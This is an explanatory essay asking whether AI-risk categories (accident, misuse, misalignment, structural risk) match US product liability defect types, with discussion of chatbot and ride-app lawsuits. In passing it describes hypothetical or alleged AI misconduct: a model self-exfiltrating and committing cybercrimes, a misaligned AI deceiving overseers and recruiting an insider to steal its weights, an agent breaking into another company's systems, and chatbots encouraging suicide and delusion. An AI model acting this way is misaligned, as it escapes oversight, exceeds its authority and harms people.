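# Does the accident versus misuse split in AI risk map onto product liability defect categories?

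## What does each framework sort?

AI safety researchers commonly sort the serious harms that AI might cause into accidents, misuse and structural risks. Product liability law, which is older, lets a person injured by a dangerous product recover money from a company that made or sold it. In the United States, the injured person usually has to show one of three kinds of defect: a flaw in the product's manufacturing, design or warnings.

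The two schemes developed separately but now apply to the same events. If a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a drug and the patient falls ill, a safety researcher will probably call it an accident, and the patient's lawyer will look for a defect. Whether the two labels are equivalent matters to anyone who hopes lawsuits will push developers, the companies that train AI models, to build safer systems. The law may not let anyone sue over some of the harms that worry safety researchers.

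### Accidents, misuse and structural risk

By 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) kept both categories and added a third. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define an accident as harm that arises when an AI system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Their standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits something. Harm can count as an accident under this definition whether or not anyone was careless.

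Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "misuse" to mean using AI unethically. The clearest cases involve malice, such as a fraudster using realistic synthetic audio or video to trick people into handing over their passwords. More recent accounts are narrower. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has a category of malicious use, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes as someone intentionally using AI to cause harm. "Deliberate misuse" is a safer name for this, because lawyers also speak of product misuse, a wider idea that includes a customer carelessly or innocently using a product in a way its maker did not intend.

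Structural risk is harder to picture because it can arise without anything breaking or anyone behaving badly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a state might lose that confidence and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the war itself involved no AI systems. A risk is structural when changing one actor's behaviour would leave the danger roughly unchanged.

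Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant the scheme as a guide to intervention. The aim with misuse is to change a wrongdoer's motives or cut off access to the technology, and the aim with accidents is to make engineers more competent and more cautious. Structural risks call for coordinated change through shared norms and institutions. They criticized the older categories, misuse and accident, for focusing attention on the last step before the harm, when the chain of causes is often much longer.

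They illustrate this with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. The same death can therefore be classed both as an accident and as the result of structural pressure. The headings are better understood as perspectives on an event than as mutually exclusive categories, and other researchers have since disputed the boundaries between them.

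### What an injured person has to prove

A tort is a wrongful or injurious act for which the person harmed can sue, usually for money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate people, to deter dangerous conduct and to punish it. State judges developed most of the rules case by case, although legislatures increasingly intervene.

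The most common tort is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A claimant has to prove duty, breach, damage and causation. When a driver looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian, all four are present. The driver owed the pedestrian a duty of reasonable care and breached it by looking away from the road. The pedestrian suffered damage of a kind that courts recognise, such as a broken leg. Courts are much less willing to hear claims for purely economic losses, such as missed revenue. Finally, the breach caused the damage, because the injury would not have happened without it and the link between the two is direct enough that it makes sense to hold the driver responsible. Whether the link is direct enough usually depends on whether the driver could reasonably have anticipated the injury.

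A court needs an injured claimant, a defendant and a provable link between them. The safety scheme requires none of these, so researchers can discuss a structural risk or a future accident years before anyone is hurt, and without naming who would be at fault.

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, so the defendant is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. Product liability is the best-known example. According to the Congressional Research Service, the claimant must still generally show that the defendant was a commercial seller of such products and sold this one, that the product was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. Courts have justified the rule partly by arguing that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the customer it injures.

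Product liability is only partly strict, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of its rules are truly strict, but the usual tests for design and warning defects are close to a test of whether the company behaved reasonably. How strict the law is in a given case therefore depends a good deal on which defect the claimant alleges.

### Three defects in a ladder

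The standard list of defects comes from a Restatement, a book in which the American Law Institute, a private body of prominent judges, lawyers and professors, tries to condense thousands of court decisions into a set of rules. Restatements are commentary and are not binding, as Darvil explains in *Restatements of the Law* (2008), a guide for law students, but many courts find them highly persuasive. Courts in every American jurisdiction routinely cite them, according to Balganesh's *Relying on Restatements* (2022).

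In section 402A of its second Restatement of Torts (1965), the American Law Institute endorsed strict liability for anyone who sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, and most states adopted the rule. In 1998 the institute published the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Section 2, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints in full, divides defects into three kinds.

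Suppose a ladder's design calls for sound steel rivets, but one ladder leaves the factory with a cracked rivet. That ladder has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its intended design. The maker can be liable even if it inspected every unit with all possible care.

Now suppose the plans themselves call for a rivet too weak for the loads that people put on ladders. Every ladder matches the plans and every ladder is dangerous. This is a design defect, and the claimant has more to prove. The risk must have been foreseeable, a reasonable alternative design must have been available that would have reduced it, and the failure to adopt that alternative must have left the ladder "not reasonably safe". (Some courts apply a different test, which turns on what an ordinary consumer would expect.)

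University of Minnesota's *Product Liability*, a textbook chapter about a student whose ladder buckles during a roofing job, gives rivets that were likely to break under weight as an example of defective design. That is correct if the weak rivets were in the plans, but if they were a bad batch, the ladder has a manufacturing defect. The rivets could break the same way in either case, so only a comparison between the ladder and the plans can show which defect it has.

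The third kind, a warning defect, concerns what the maker tells people. A well-built, well-designed ladder can still collapse if the user leans it against the wall at a poor angle. Users foreseeably do this, so a maker that gave no instructions may be liable if reasonable ones could have reduced the danger. But the maker need not warn of obvious dangers. Justia's *Types of Products Liability Legal Claims* gives the example that a person can fall off a ladder.

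The choice of category can affect the outcome of a case. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, which CALI reprints, a man said that the rear axle of his nearly new truck had come loose and made him crash. The jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded him $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that a manufacturing defect requires a departure from the maker's own specifications. Without that instruction, the court reasoned, jurors might have held Ford liable for a design fault. In Texas, a design claim fails unless the claimant proves that a safer alternative existed.

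Other states need not follow Texas or the Restatement. Pennsylvania's highest court expressly declined to adopt the 1998 volume in *Tincher v. Omega Flex*, a 2014 decision that *A World After Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2017) examines. States disagree most sharply about design defects. About half have dropped or restricted the consumer expectations test, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024). *A Quarter Century After the Products Liability Restatement* (Twerski, 2025) finds that most jurisdictions now look for a reasonable alternative design. Twerski co-drafted the Restatement, so he has some stake in its success, but Clune, who argues for the rival test, describes a similar drift. Because states still differ, a claimant may win in one and lose in another on identical facts.

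The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024 and chose to draft principles instead of a Restatement. Mark Geistfeld, the New York University law professor who leads the project with Ramakrishnan, explained in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that there were too few court decisions for a Restatement to summarise usefully. Whether an AI model is a "product" at all remains unsettled in most states.

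### The simple mapping and why it is doubtful

The two schemes suggest an obvious mapping. An accident would correspond to a product defect. Misuse would correspond to the maker's defence that the customer used the product in a way the maker never intended, and so should bear the blame. A structural risk would give rise to no claim, because it involves no defective product and no single culprit.

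The mapping has some support. Product liability deals mainly with injuries that nobody wanted, and both fields use the term "misuse". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on whether insurers could help make advanced AI safer, separates accidents from intentional attacks and misuse on the ground that wrongdoers cannot buy cover for the latter. Courts may be able to use a similar distinction if insurers can.

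The two schemes sort by different things. The safety scheme sorts harms largely by intention, according to whether somebody meant the harm, nobody did, or it arose from a situation in which any one person's intentions hardly mattered. Section 2 of the Restatement sorts defects by which standard the product failed to meet: the maker's own plans, a feasible safer design, or adequate instructions. None of these categories depends on who meant harm, so knowing that an event was an accident does not show which standard the product failed, or whether it failed any.

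A product may injure someone even though it works exactly as it should. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car that showed no sign of a fault. Other accidents involve no sale on which to base a product claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. Safety researchers would call that an accident, but Ramakrishnan notes that product liability covers only harm that results from the sale or distribution of a product. This developer had sold and distributed nothing, so the victims would have to sue in negligence.

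Misuse fits its supposed counterpart no better. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a company that releases a powerful model without checking how criminals might exploit it and without effective safeguards. A criminal then uses it to build a computer worm that causes millions of dollars in damage. They think it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law, though they expect courts in some states to refuse such claims. Here the misuse is part of the case against the developer, because the missing safeguards were meant to prevent it.

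Sometimes the parties disagree about which label applies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts a case in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, steered into a highway barrier and the driver died. The plaintiffs alleged a design defect, while Tesla blamed the driver's misuse and inattention. Tesla was alleging product misuse, and nobody suggested that the driver intended to crash, so a safety researcher would be wrong to classify the crash as deliberate misuse because Tesla used the word "misuse".

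The last part of the mapping, from structural risk to "no claim", is the strongest, but it has exceptions. Structural pressure lay behind the Uber crash, but identifiable engineers turned off a brake, and a court could ask whether a reasonable company would have allowed it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves mention legal liability among the ways governments alter structural pressures, which would make little sense if liability could never affect them. "No claim" seems much more accurate when the damage is diffuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider tort law poorly equipped for harms like election interference, which do not easily count as bodily injury or property damage.

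Six cases press on the mapping at different points:

- A chatbot misstates the dose of a drug to a patient who asked an ordinary question and trusted the answer.
- A user gets a model's help with a cyberattack that the user could not have carried out alone.
- A thief steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and uses them to injure people who had no dealings with its developer.
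- A chatbot feeds a user's delusion that a relative is plotting against him, and he attacks the relative, much as the plaintiffs allege in one of the suits against OpenAI that Ramakrishnan discusses.
- An AI agent, meaning a model that plans and carries out tasks on a computer, breaks into an outside company's system although nobody told it to; Ramakrishnan reports that a model in use inside a company has already done this.
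- Several developers cut back their safety testing because each expects the others to release first, and people come to harm that no one developer could have prevented by slowing down alone.

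## Does the safety field's split say who is responsible?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of an accident leaves open whether anyone is to blame, and the safety schemes that came before and after it mostly do too. When a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose "by accident," someone may therefore still be at fault, even though the phrase can suggest otherwise.

### What "accident" meant in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early and much-cited definition of accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other errors in building the system. This definition covers both carelessness and errors that a careful designer might also make.

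"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong, using an office cleaning robot as its example. The designers might write down the wrong goal, so that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision. They might know the right goal but be unable to check it often enough, so that a robot that has learned to throw out stray sweet wrappers also throws out a stray phone. Or they might choose the right goal but train the robot on too little data, so that it could try a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Each diagnosis leads to a research problem, and researchers can make the diagnosis without knowing whether the designers were negligent.

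Suppose two companies sell such a robot, and both robots push a wet mop into a socket and start a fire. One company had tested its robot for a year in hundreds of offices, none of which had that kind of socket. The other had done no testing. Amodei and colleagues would classify both fires as unsafe exploration, but a court hearing a negligence claim would treat the two companies very differently.

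This was a sensible choice for a paper meant to identify technical problems ready for experiments, and the usage has lasted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) uses "accidental" for unintended harm and states that a system can carry out its task effectively and still cause such harm.

But a diagnosis of the design can miss problems in the organisation around it. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the 2016 categories with official findings on two fatal crashes, including the 2018 Uber crash. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined how Uber ran its tests as well as the car's technology. The test driver had been looking at a phone. Managers could review their drivers' behaviour but rarely did, and the board named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause.

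The other crash killed a Tesla driver in Florida in 2016, when the car's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it too much. Investigators also faulted Tesla because monitoring drivers' handling of the steering wheel was not an effective enough way to check that they were paying attention.

Both crashes remain accidents in the safety sense. But a researcher who asks only which part of the design failed would examine the vision software and might never consider the managers. The crashes show that such a diagnosis can miss the facts that decide a negligence case, though two crashes can't show how often this happens.

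### Krueger's objection and the replies

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objects to using either term for existential risk ("x-risk"), which here means human extinction. He argues that talk of accidents absolves the people who develop and deploy a dangerous technology, although they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He thinks "misuse" is no better, because it suggests a villain who wanted the disaster, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He instead expects somewhat selfish people to accept a risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He considers them to blame for the harm even though they do not intend it.

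Several researchers replied under Krueger's post that people are blamed for accidents all the time. John Wentworth said that the word "accident" made him think of industrial accidents, which usually involve a painfully obvious risk that nobody had dealt with. Rohin Shah cited the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes people call accidents while also blaming Boeing. Steven Byrnes cited the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. President Carter's commission on the meltdown had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame in its report. Byrnes also imagined a driver who shuts his eyes on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA, and who is still to blame.

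These examples show that "accident" is compatible with blame, but not that most readers take it that way, and neither side had much evidence on that question. Krueger could not point to a specific conversation in which the word had misled people, though he said that it came up regularly. Olivier Coutu, another commenter, noted that road safety specialists are moving away from "accident" because it suggests that no one was at fault. Shah granted that the word can convey blamelessness in some settings, but not when someone deploys a technology or a product, an exception that covers most of product liability.

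Krueger later clarified that his main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. Byrnes agreed on that point and described a war in which each side uses a powerful AI to win and the crossfire kills everyone. He would not call that misuse, because neither side has to be a bad actor. He would not call it an accident either, because each AI was doing roughly what its generals wanted.

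One commenter suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Rob Bensinger's reply is the best argument in the exchange for keeping fault out of the classification. He argues that researchers who hear about "recklessness risk" will not feel reckless, so they will decide the warning is meant for someone else. The discussion then shifts to the developers' psychology and away from the AI's properties, which people need to understand before anything goes wrong.

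Lawyers, who usually arrive after the harm, need finer distinctions. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Krueger recommends, listed five, from most to least blameworthy:

- intent;
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect;
- recklessness, where the person knows there is a chance of harm;
- negligence, where the person should have known;
- accident, where nobody could have been expected to know.

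On this list, "accident" means that no one was at fault. In a reply to comments, the post's author tentatively suggested a different meaning, roughly harm that comes mostly from incompetence. Byrnes wanted the word to cover every bad outcome the designers didn't want, even if they had been grossly negligent. So a lawyer who finds "accident" in a safety paper has to check which meaning the writer intended.

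Even the most innocent meaning of "accident" would not determine legal responsibility. The maker of the ladder with the cracked rivet can be liable despite taking all possible care, so harm at the bottom of the commenter's list may still lead to a successful claim.

### Whose intent was bad?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, dropped "accident" as a category in April 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose lead author is the Rohin Shah of the Boeing example, were planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental work. They describe four areas of risk:

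- **Misuse:** a user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. A hacker might get its help in attacking critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It might give its overseers a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
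- **Structural risks:** the same idea as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme, with AI systems counted among the interacting actors.

The old category of accidents now falls mainly under misalignment and mistakes, and the boundary between those two depends on what the system "knew". Shah and colleagues define this broadly: a system knows about a reason for its output if that reason is present in the model or its training, even if the model could never put it into words. One of their examples of misalignment is a lending model that rejects more applicants from a minority group because some part of it responds to group membership. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral, that is a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system.

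Calling the lending model misaligned places the problem inside the model. The developer may have trained it on data that any competent engineer would have rejected, or the bias may have come from a source that nobody could reasonably have suspected. An applicant who was denied a loan and wanted to sue for negligence would need to know which of these happened.

Shah and colleagues separate the areas largely by which actor, if any, had bad intent. In misuse it is the user, in misalignment it is the AI, and in mistakes and structural risks it is no one. The definitions of misuse, misalignment and mistakes cover harm only if the developer did not want it. They therefore assume good intentions on the part of the developer, the company an injured person is most likely to sue. A developer that deliberately built a model to injure people would fall outside all three definitions. This gap does not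 contradict the paper, which states that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

The reason for dividing risks in this way is practical, as it was for Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Each area groups harms that respond to similar precautions:

- Against misuse, a developer can restrict access, watch for dangerous requests and protect the model's weights from theft.
- Against misalignment, it can improve the oversight that a model receives in training, and then treat the finished model as it would an employee it does not fully trust.
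- Mistakes call for ordinary safety engineering, such as releasing a system in stages or checking its actions before they take effect.
- Structural risks mostly lie beyond one developer's reach, so the paper leaves them aside.

Confusing misuse with misalignment could make matters worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that is better at doing what its operators want is also more useful to operators who want something terrible. This is a good reason to keep the two categories separate, but it is unrelated to who is to blame.

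The party to blame for a harm and the party expected to prevent it differ most clearly in misuse. The hacker who attacks a power station is the obvious wrongdoer, yet almost every precaution that Shah and colleagues recommend is a job for the developer. "Misuse" therefore shouldn't be read as "the user's responsibility". If a developer had ignored the recommended precautions, a claimant might even cite them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

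The paper words its definition of structural risks loosely in one place, an overview chart that describes them as cases where "no single agent is at fault". That is close to what Shah had told Krueger the word suggested to him. The full definition requires only that changing one actor would not have prevented the harm. If ten companies are all careless, reform at one of them may not prevent the harm, but that doesn't make the conduct of the other nine, or of the ten together, acceptable. Whether a court could hold any of them liable is a separate question about causation.

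### Where other schemes put the same harms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which surveys the evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations. "Malfunctions" covers reliability problems, such as fabricated information, and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human control with no clear way to regain it. The category therefore includes both what DeepMind calls mistakes and much of what it calls misalignment.

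"Systemic risks" are those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Bengio and colleagues discuss two, the effects on jobs and on human autonomy. They treat the race among developers, a standard example of structural risk, as an obstacle to managing risk instead, because it pressures companies to favour speed over caution. Lawyers should also be careful with the term because the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

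Some harms don't fit neatly into any of the three. The manipulation section of the chapter on malicious use also covers AI companions that their developers optimised to keep users engaged. Studies have found that such products can foster psychological dependence and reinforce harmful beliefs. Bengio and colleagues call these effects unintended, so malice doesn't explain them. But "malfunction" doesn't obviously fit either. Inside Privacy summarises it as a system failing or operating outside its intended parameters, and an app built to keep people talking may be working as planned. A court would want to know when the developer learned of the effect and what it did next, and neither heading shows this.

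In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Where the descriptions allowed, they coded separately whether a human or an AI caused each risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system was deployed. This coding can record combinations that "accident or misuse" obscures, such as a human error made long before release.

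The results suggest that the split between accident and misuse leaves out many risks. Harm that a human intentionally causes after deployment, the textbook case of misuse, makes up 18% of the catalogue. Harm that an AI unintentionally causes after deployment, the textbook accident, makes up another 14%. About two-thirds of the risks fit neither description, although some of these are described too vaguely to classify. The percentages measure what people write about, not how often each kind of harm occurs.

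Of these schemes, the MIT-led repository comes closest to identifying who caused a risk, but it does not identify who was at fault. Its "Human" code covers a developer's choice of poor training data, whether or not a reasonable developer would have chosen better. The coders also followed each document's presentation, so the same bias can receive different codes if one author attributes it to badly chosen data and another to a decision by the AI.

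The schemes disagree most about the conduct that worries Krueger, in which a developer releases a product that it expects, but does not want, to do some harm. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which on a plain reading includes this harm. Under Shah and colleagues' scheme, the harm could still be a mistake or a misalignment, because the developer did not intend it. Amodei and colleagues' broadest description of an accident requires the result to be unexpected, which would exclude this case. None of the three schemes has a category for recklessness.

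### One theft under four schemes

Shah and colleagues describe a case that belongs in two areas at once, in which a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. Suppose the recruit is an employee of the developer who then uses the stolen copy to attack a hospital's computers.

| Scheme | Main question | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Where did the design process go wrong? | An accident as far as the model's behaviour goes, perhaps from a badly chosen objective; the employee's crime is outside the scheme |
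| Shah and colleagues | Which actor, if any, had bad intent? | Misalignment and misuse |
| Bengio and colleagues | Did the harm come from malice, malfunction or widespread deployment? | Malicious use, plus a malfunction if the model has escaped human control |
| Slattery and colleagues | Who or what caused it, was it expected, and when did it arise? | Human–AI interaction (coded "other"); intentional; before or after deployment, depending on whether the model was already in public use |

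Every entry in the table would be the same for the following two versions of the developer. The first let very few people handle the weights, allowed none of them to copy the files alone, and monitored the model's contact with staff, but the employee got around these controls in a way no security expert had foreseen. The second kept the weights on a server from which any engineer could copy them, and had ignored a written warning about it.

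Shah and colleagues would also give both developers much the same advice, to combine precautions against misuse with those against misalignment. The hospital's lawyer would start with the open server and the ignored warning.

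## When does product liability reach an AI system at all?

Those facts would support a negligence claim, but the hospital probably could not bring a product liability claim. Before considering defects, a court must find that the AI system is a product and that the defendant sold or otherwise distributed it commercially. Courts disagree about whether software can be a product. The commercial distribution requirement excludes cases like the hospital's, where the harm came from a copy that the developer never sold.

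### Can software be a product?

Section 19 of the 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, can qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property.

*From Code to Courtroom*, a briefing by the practising lawyers Berbari and Laws, reports that until recently American courts usually treated software as a service or as information. In 2000, for example, a federal court in Kentucky rejected a product liability claim over video games, reasoning that thoughts, ideas and expressive content are not products. Some legislatures have written this view into statute. Tennessee's definition covers "any tangible object or goods produced", and Ohio's requires tangible personal property, which leaves judges in those states less room to adapt the law to software.

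Such a statute might even take away a claimant's ordinary claims without providing a product claim in their place. Curley (2025) reported in *Ohio Justices Asked If Product Liability Law Covers Uber, Lyft* that in July 2025 a federal judge asked Ohio's Supreme Court whether the state's product liability act abolishes claims against Uber and Lyft over a car accident, even though their apps do not fit the act's definition of a product.

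The European Union avoided this dispute by defining software as a product in its new directive. Berbari and Laws describe a bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act, that would do the same for AI systems. Without such a law, American courts must decide the question case by case.

### A chatbot before a federal court

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the first major ruling on a chatbot in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. Over the following months he spent more time alone, left his school basketball team and did worse in class. In February 2024 he asked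 the chatbot what it would say if he could "come home" right now, and it encouraged him to. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on language models. The court was deciding whether to dismiss the case at the outset, a stage when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Nobody has proved this account at trial.

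Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Judge Conway held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, but not for claims that arose from the ideas or expressions inside it. Some of Garcia's complaints concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app's design. The app did not confirm users' ages, it had no mechanism for reporting problems, it gave users no way to exclude indecent material, and its characters imitated human habits such as pausing to type.

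Courts had drawn this distinction before. Those that refused to treat a game's ideas as a product had often accepted that the cartridge or disc was one. A Florida trial court had already extended the reasoning to software in 2022, in a case about a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver. The claim was that Lyft's app had distracted the driver, and it did not depend on any idea the app expressed.

Setzer's death was harder to separate from what the chatbot wrote. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what the app does.

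His objection is strongest when the problem is the words themselves. A patient harmed by following a chatbot's wrong drug dose would be complaining about a false statement, which looks like content, and not about age checks or typing pauses. A lawyer could recast the complaint as one about design by arguing that the developer should have made the chatbot check doses against a medical database. Conway's reasoning seems to allow that, but it would then let lawyers recast almost any complaint about content in the same way.

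The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred every claim, because users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had let challenge a law on behalf of young men who wanted to buy its beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had compared it with video games and social media, which are protected, without explaining what made them alike. She also cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wondered whether a company is still making an expressive choice when it leaves the choice to a language model.

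Several commentators disagreed with the court. Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real uncertainty is who is speaking. A commentary from the think tank AEI points out that the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters and dialogue, which chatbots also use. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls the court's analysis cursory.

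These are good arguments for protecting the output, but they are weaker when the alleged defect is a missing reporting button. Goldman tries to extend them to an app's design by treating it as part of the developer's expression. If a higher court agreed with him, the First Amendment could defeat design claims too, and it would matter much less whether a chatbot is a product.

Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Goldman worries that any developer that supplies a model for someone else's app could now be strictly liable for the result. But Garcia alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its model into the app, and that this integration had made the app defective. A developer that only sells a deployer access to its model could argue that its case is different.

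The negligence claim also survived, and it did not depend on whether the app was a product. Conway found that the defendants owed a duty of care under Florida law because they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk.

No higher court reviewed the decision. A defendant in a federal case has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss it, and Conway denied a request for an immediate appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google settled the case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked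 to teen suicide* (2026). *Garcia* is therefore one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts may follow but don't have to.

### The same app, opposite rulings

Two months before *Garcia*, an appeal court considered a similar question about a ride app. In 2020, minors used a false name and an anonymous payment method to book a ride with Andrew Ameer, a Lyft driver in St Louis. They tried to steal his car, and one of them shot him dead. His mother alleged that the app should have verified passengers' identities, as it already did in some other states.

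In *Ameer v. Lyft, Inc* (2025), the Missouri Court of Appeals let the plaintiff's product claims go ahead and set out a two-part test. The app must be sufficiently similar to a tangible product, and the death must have resulted from a defect in the app itself, not in the company's services or business model. The court found the app similar enough because Lyft had designed it, released it to the public and profited from it, which put Lyft in the best position to control the risk. The judges disagreed on the second part, and Judge Torbitzky's dissent criticised the finding that the fatal defect arose from the app, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Missouri State Appellate Panel Allows Plaintiff to State a Claim* (2025).

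The majority saw a possible design defect in Lyft's app, even though the passengers had used it to find a victim. A safety researcher would have classified the killing as deliberate misuse if the app had been an AI system.

Other courts have reached every possible answer about such apps. The following rulings come from lists compiled by the Missouri Court of Appeals and by Ramakrishnan:

| Software | Court | Is it a product? |
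|---|---|---|
| Uber | California state court, July 2022 | No |
| Lyft | Florida state court, August 2022 | No |
| Lyft | The same Florida court, September 2022 | Yes |
| Social media platforms | California state court, October 2023 | No, but negligence claims could proceed |
| Social media platforms | Federal court in California, 2023 | Yes, for some features |
| Uber | Federal court in California, August 2024 | Yes, under California and Texas law |

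The two social media rulings show how much depends on how a judge frames the question. The state court considered the platforms as a whole. The federal court considered each alleged defect separately, including those in age verification, screen time limits and account deletion, and asked whether the feature worked like something in an ordinary consumer product. *Garcia* is closer to the federal court's approach, under which one part of a chatbot may be a product while another part is not.

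The California state courts in this list ruled against applying product liability, while the federal courts ruled in favor of it. This split could matter for OpenAI because in February 2026 a California state judge brought together a group of lawsuits over its chatbot in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The earlier state rulings came from trial courts, so they do not bind the judge who hears these cases.

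The order dealt only with whether to coordinate the suits, so its title does not settle the matter either. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed another death case against OpenAI to continue, but the dispute was about overlap with the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A law journal article from March, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), described it as still unclear whether courts would extend strict product liability to language models.

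Apps are increasingly treated as products, at least for some purposes, and a claimant who cannot show that an app is a product may still win in negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports, although the state's courts had not yet settled whether such features are products.

### Stolen weights

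Even if every court agreed that AI models are products, a claimant would still need to show that the model was sold or otherwise commercially distributed. Courts interpret this requirement broadly. Since 1970, California has applied strict liability to companies that lease goods, and the Missouri judges in *Ameer* wrote that a product "need not be actually sold" if the company put it into the stream of commerce by other means. A free chatbot open to the public would probably qualify.

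Ramakrishnan argues that this extension has a limit, because the courts that extended the rule were dealing with businesses that belonged to a chain of distribution and had a commercial motive. He describes several cases in which an AI developer meets neither condition. He prefers negligence as the main basis for AI liability, so he has a reason to emphasise the gaps in product liability. But the sale requirement is in the first section of the Restatement, and he notes that Gabriel Weil, a scholar who wants strict liability for advanced AI, makes the same point.

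In Ramakrishnan's first case, a developer protects a model's weights badly and an insider steals them. The thief then uses one of the model's dangerous capabilities to kill many people. The developer has not sold or distributed the model, so product liability does not apply.

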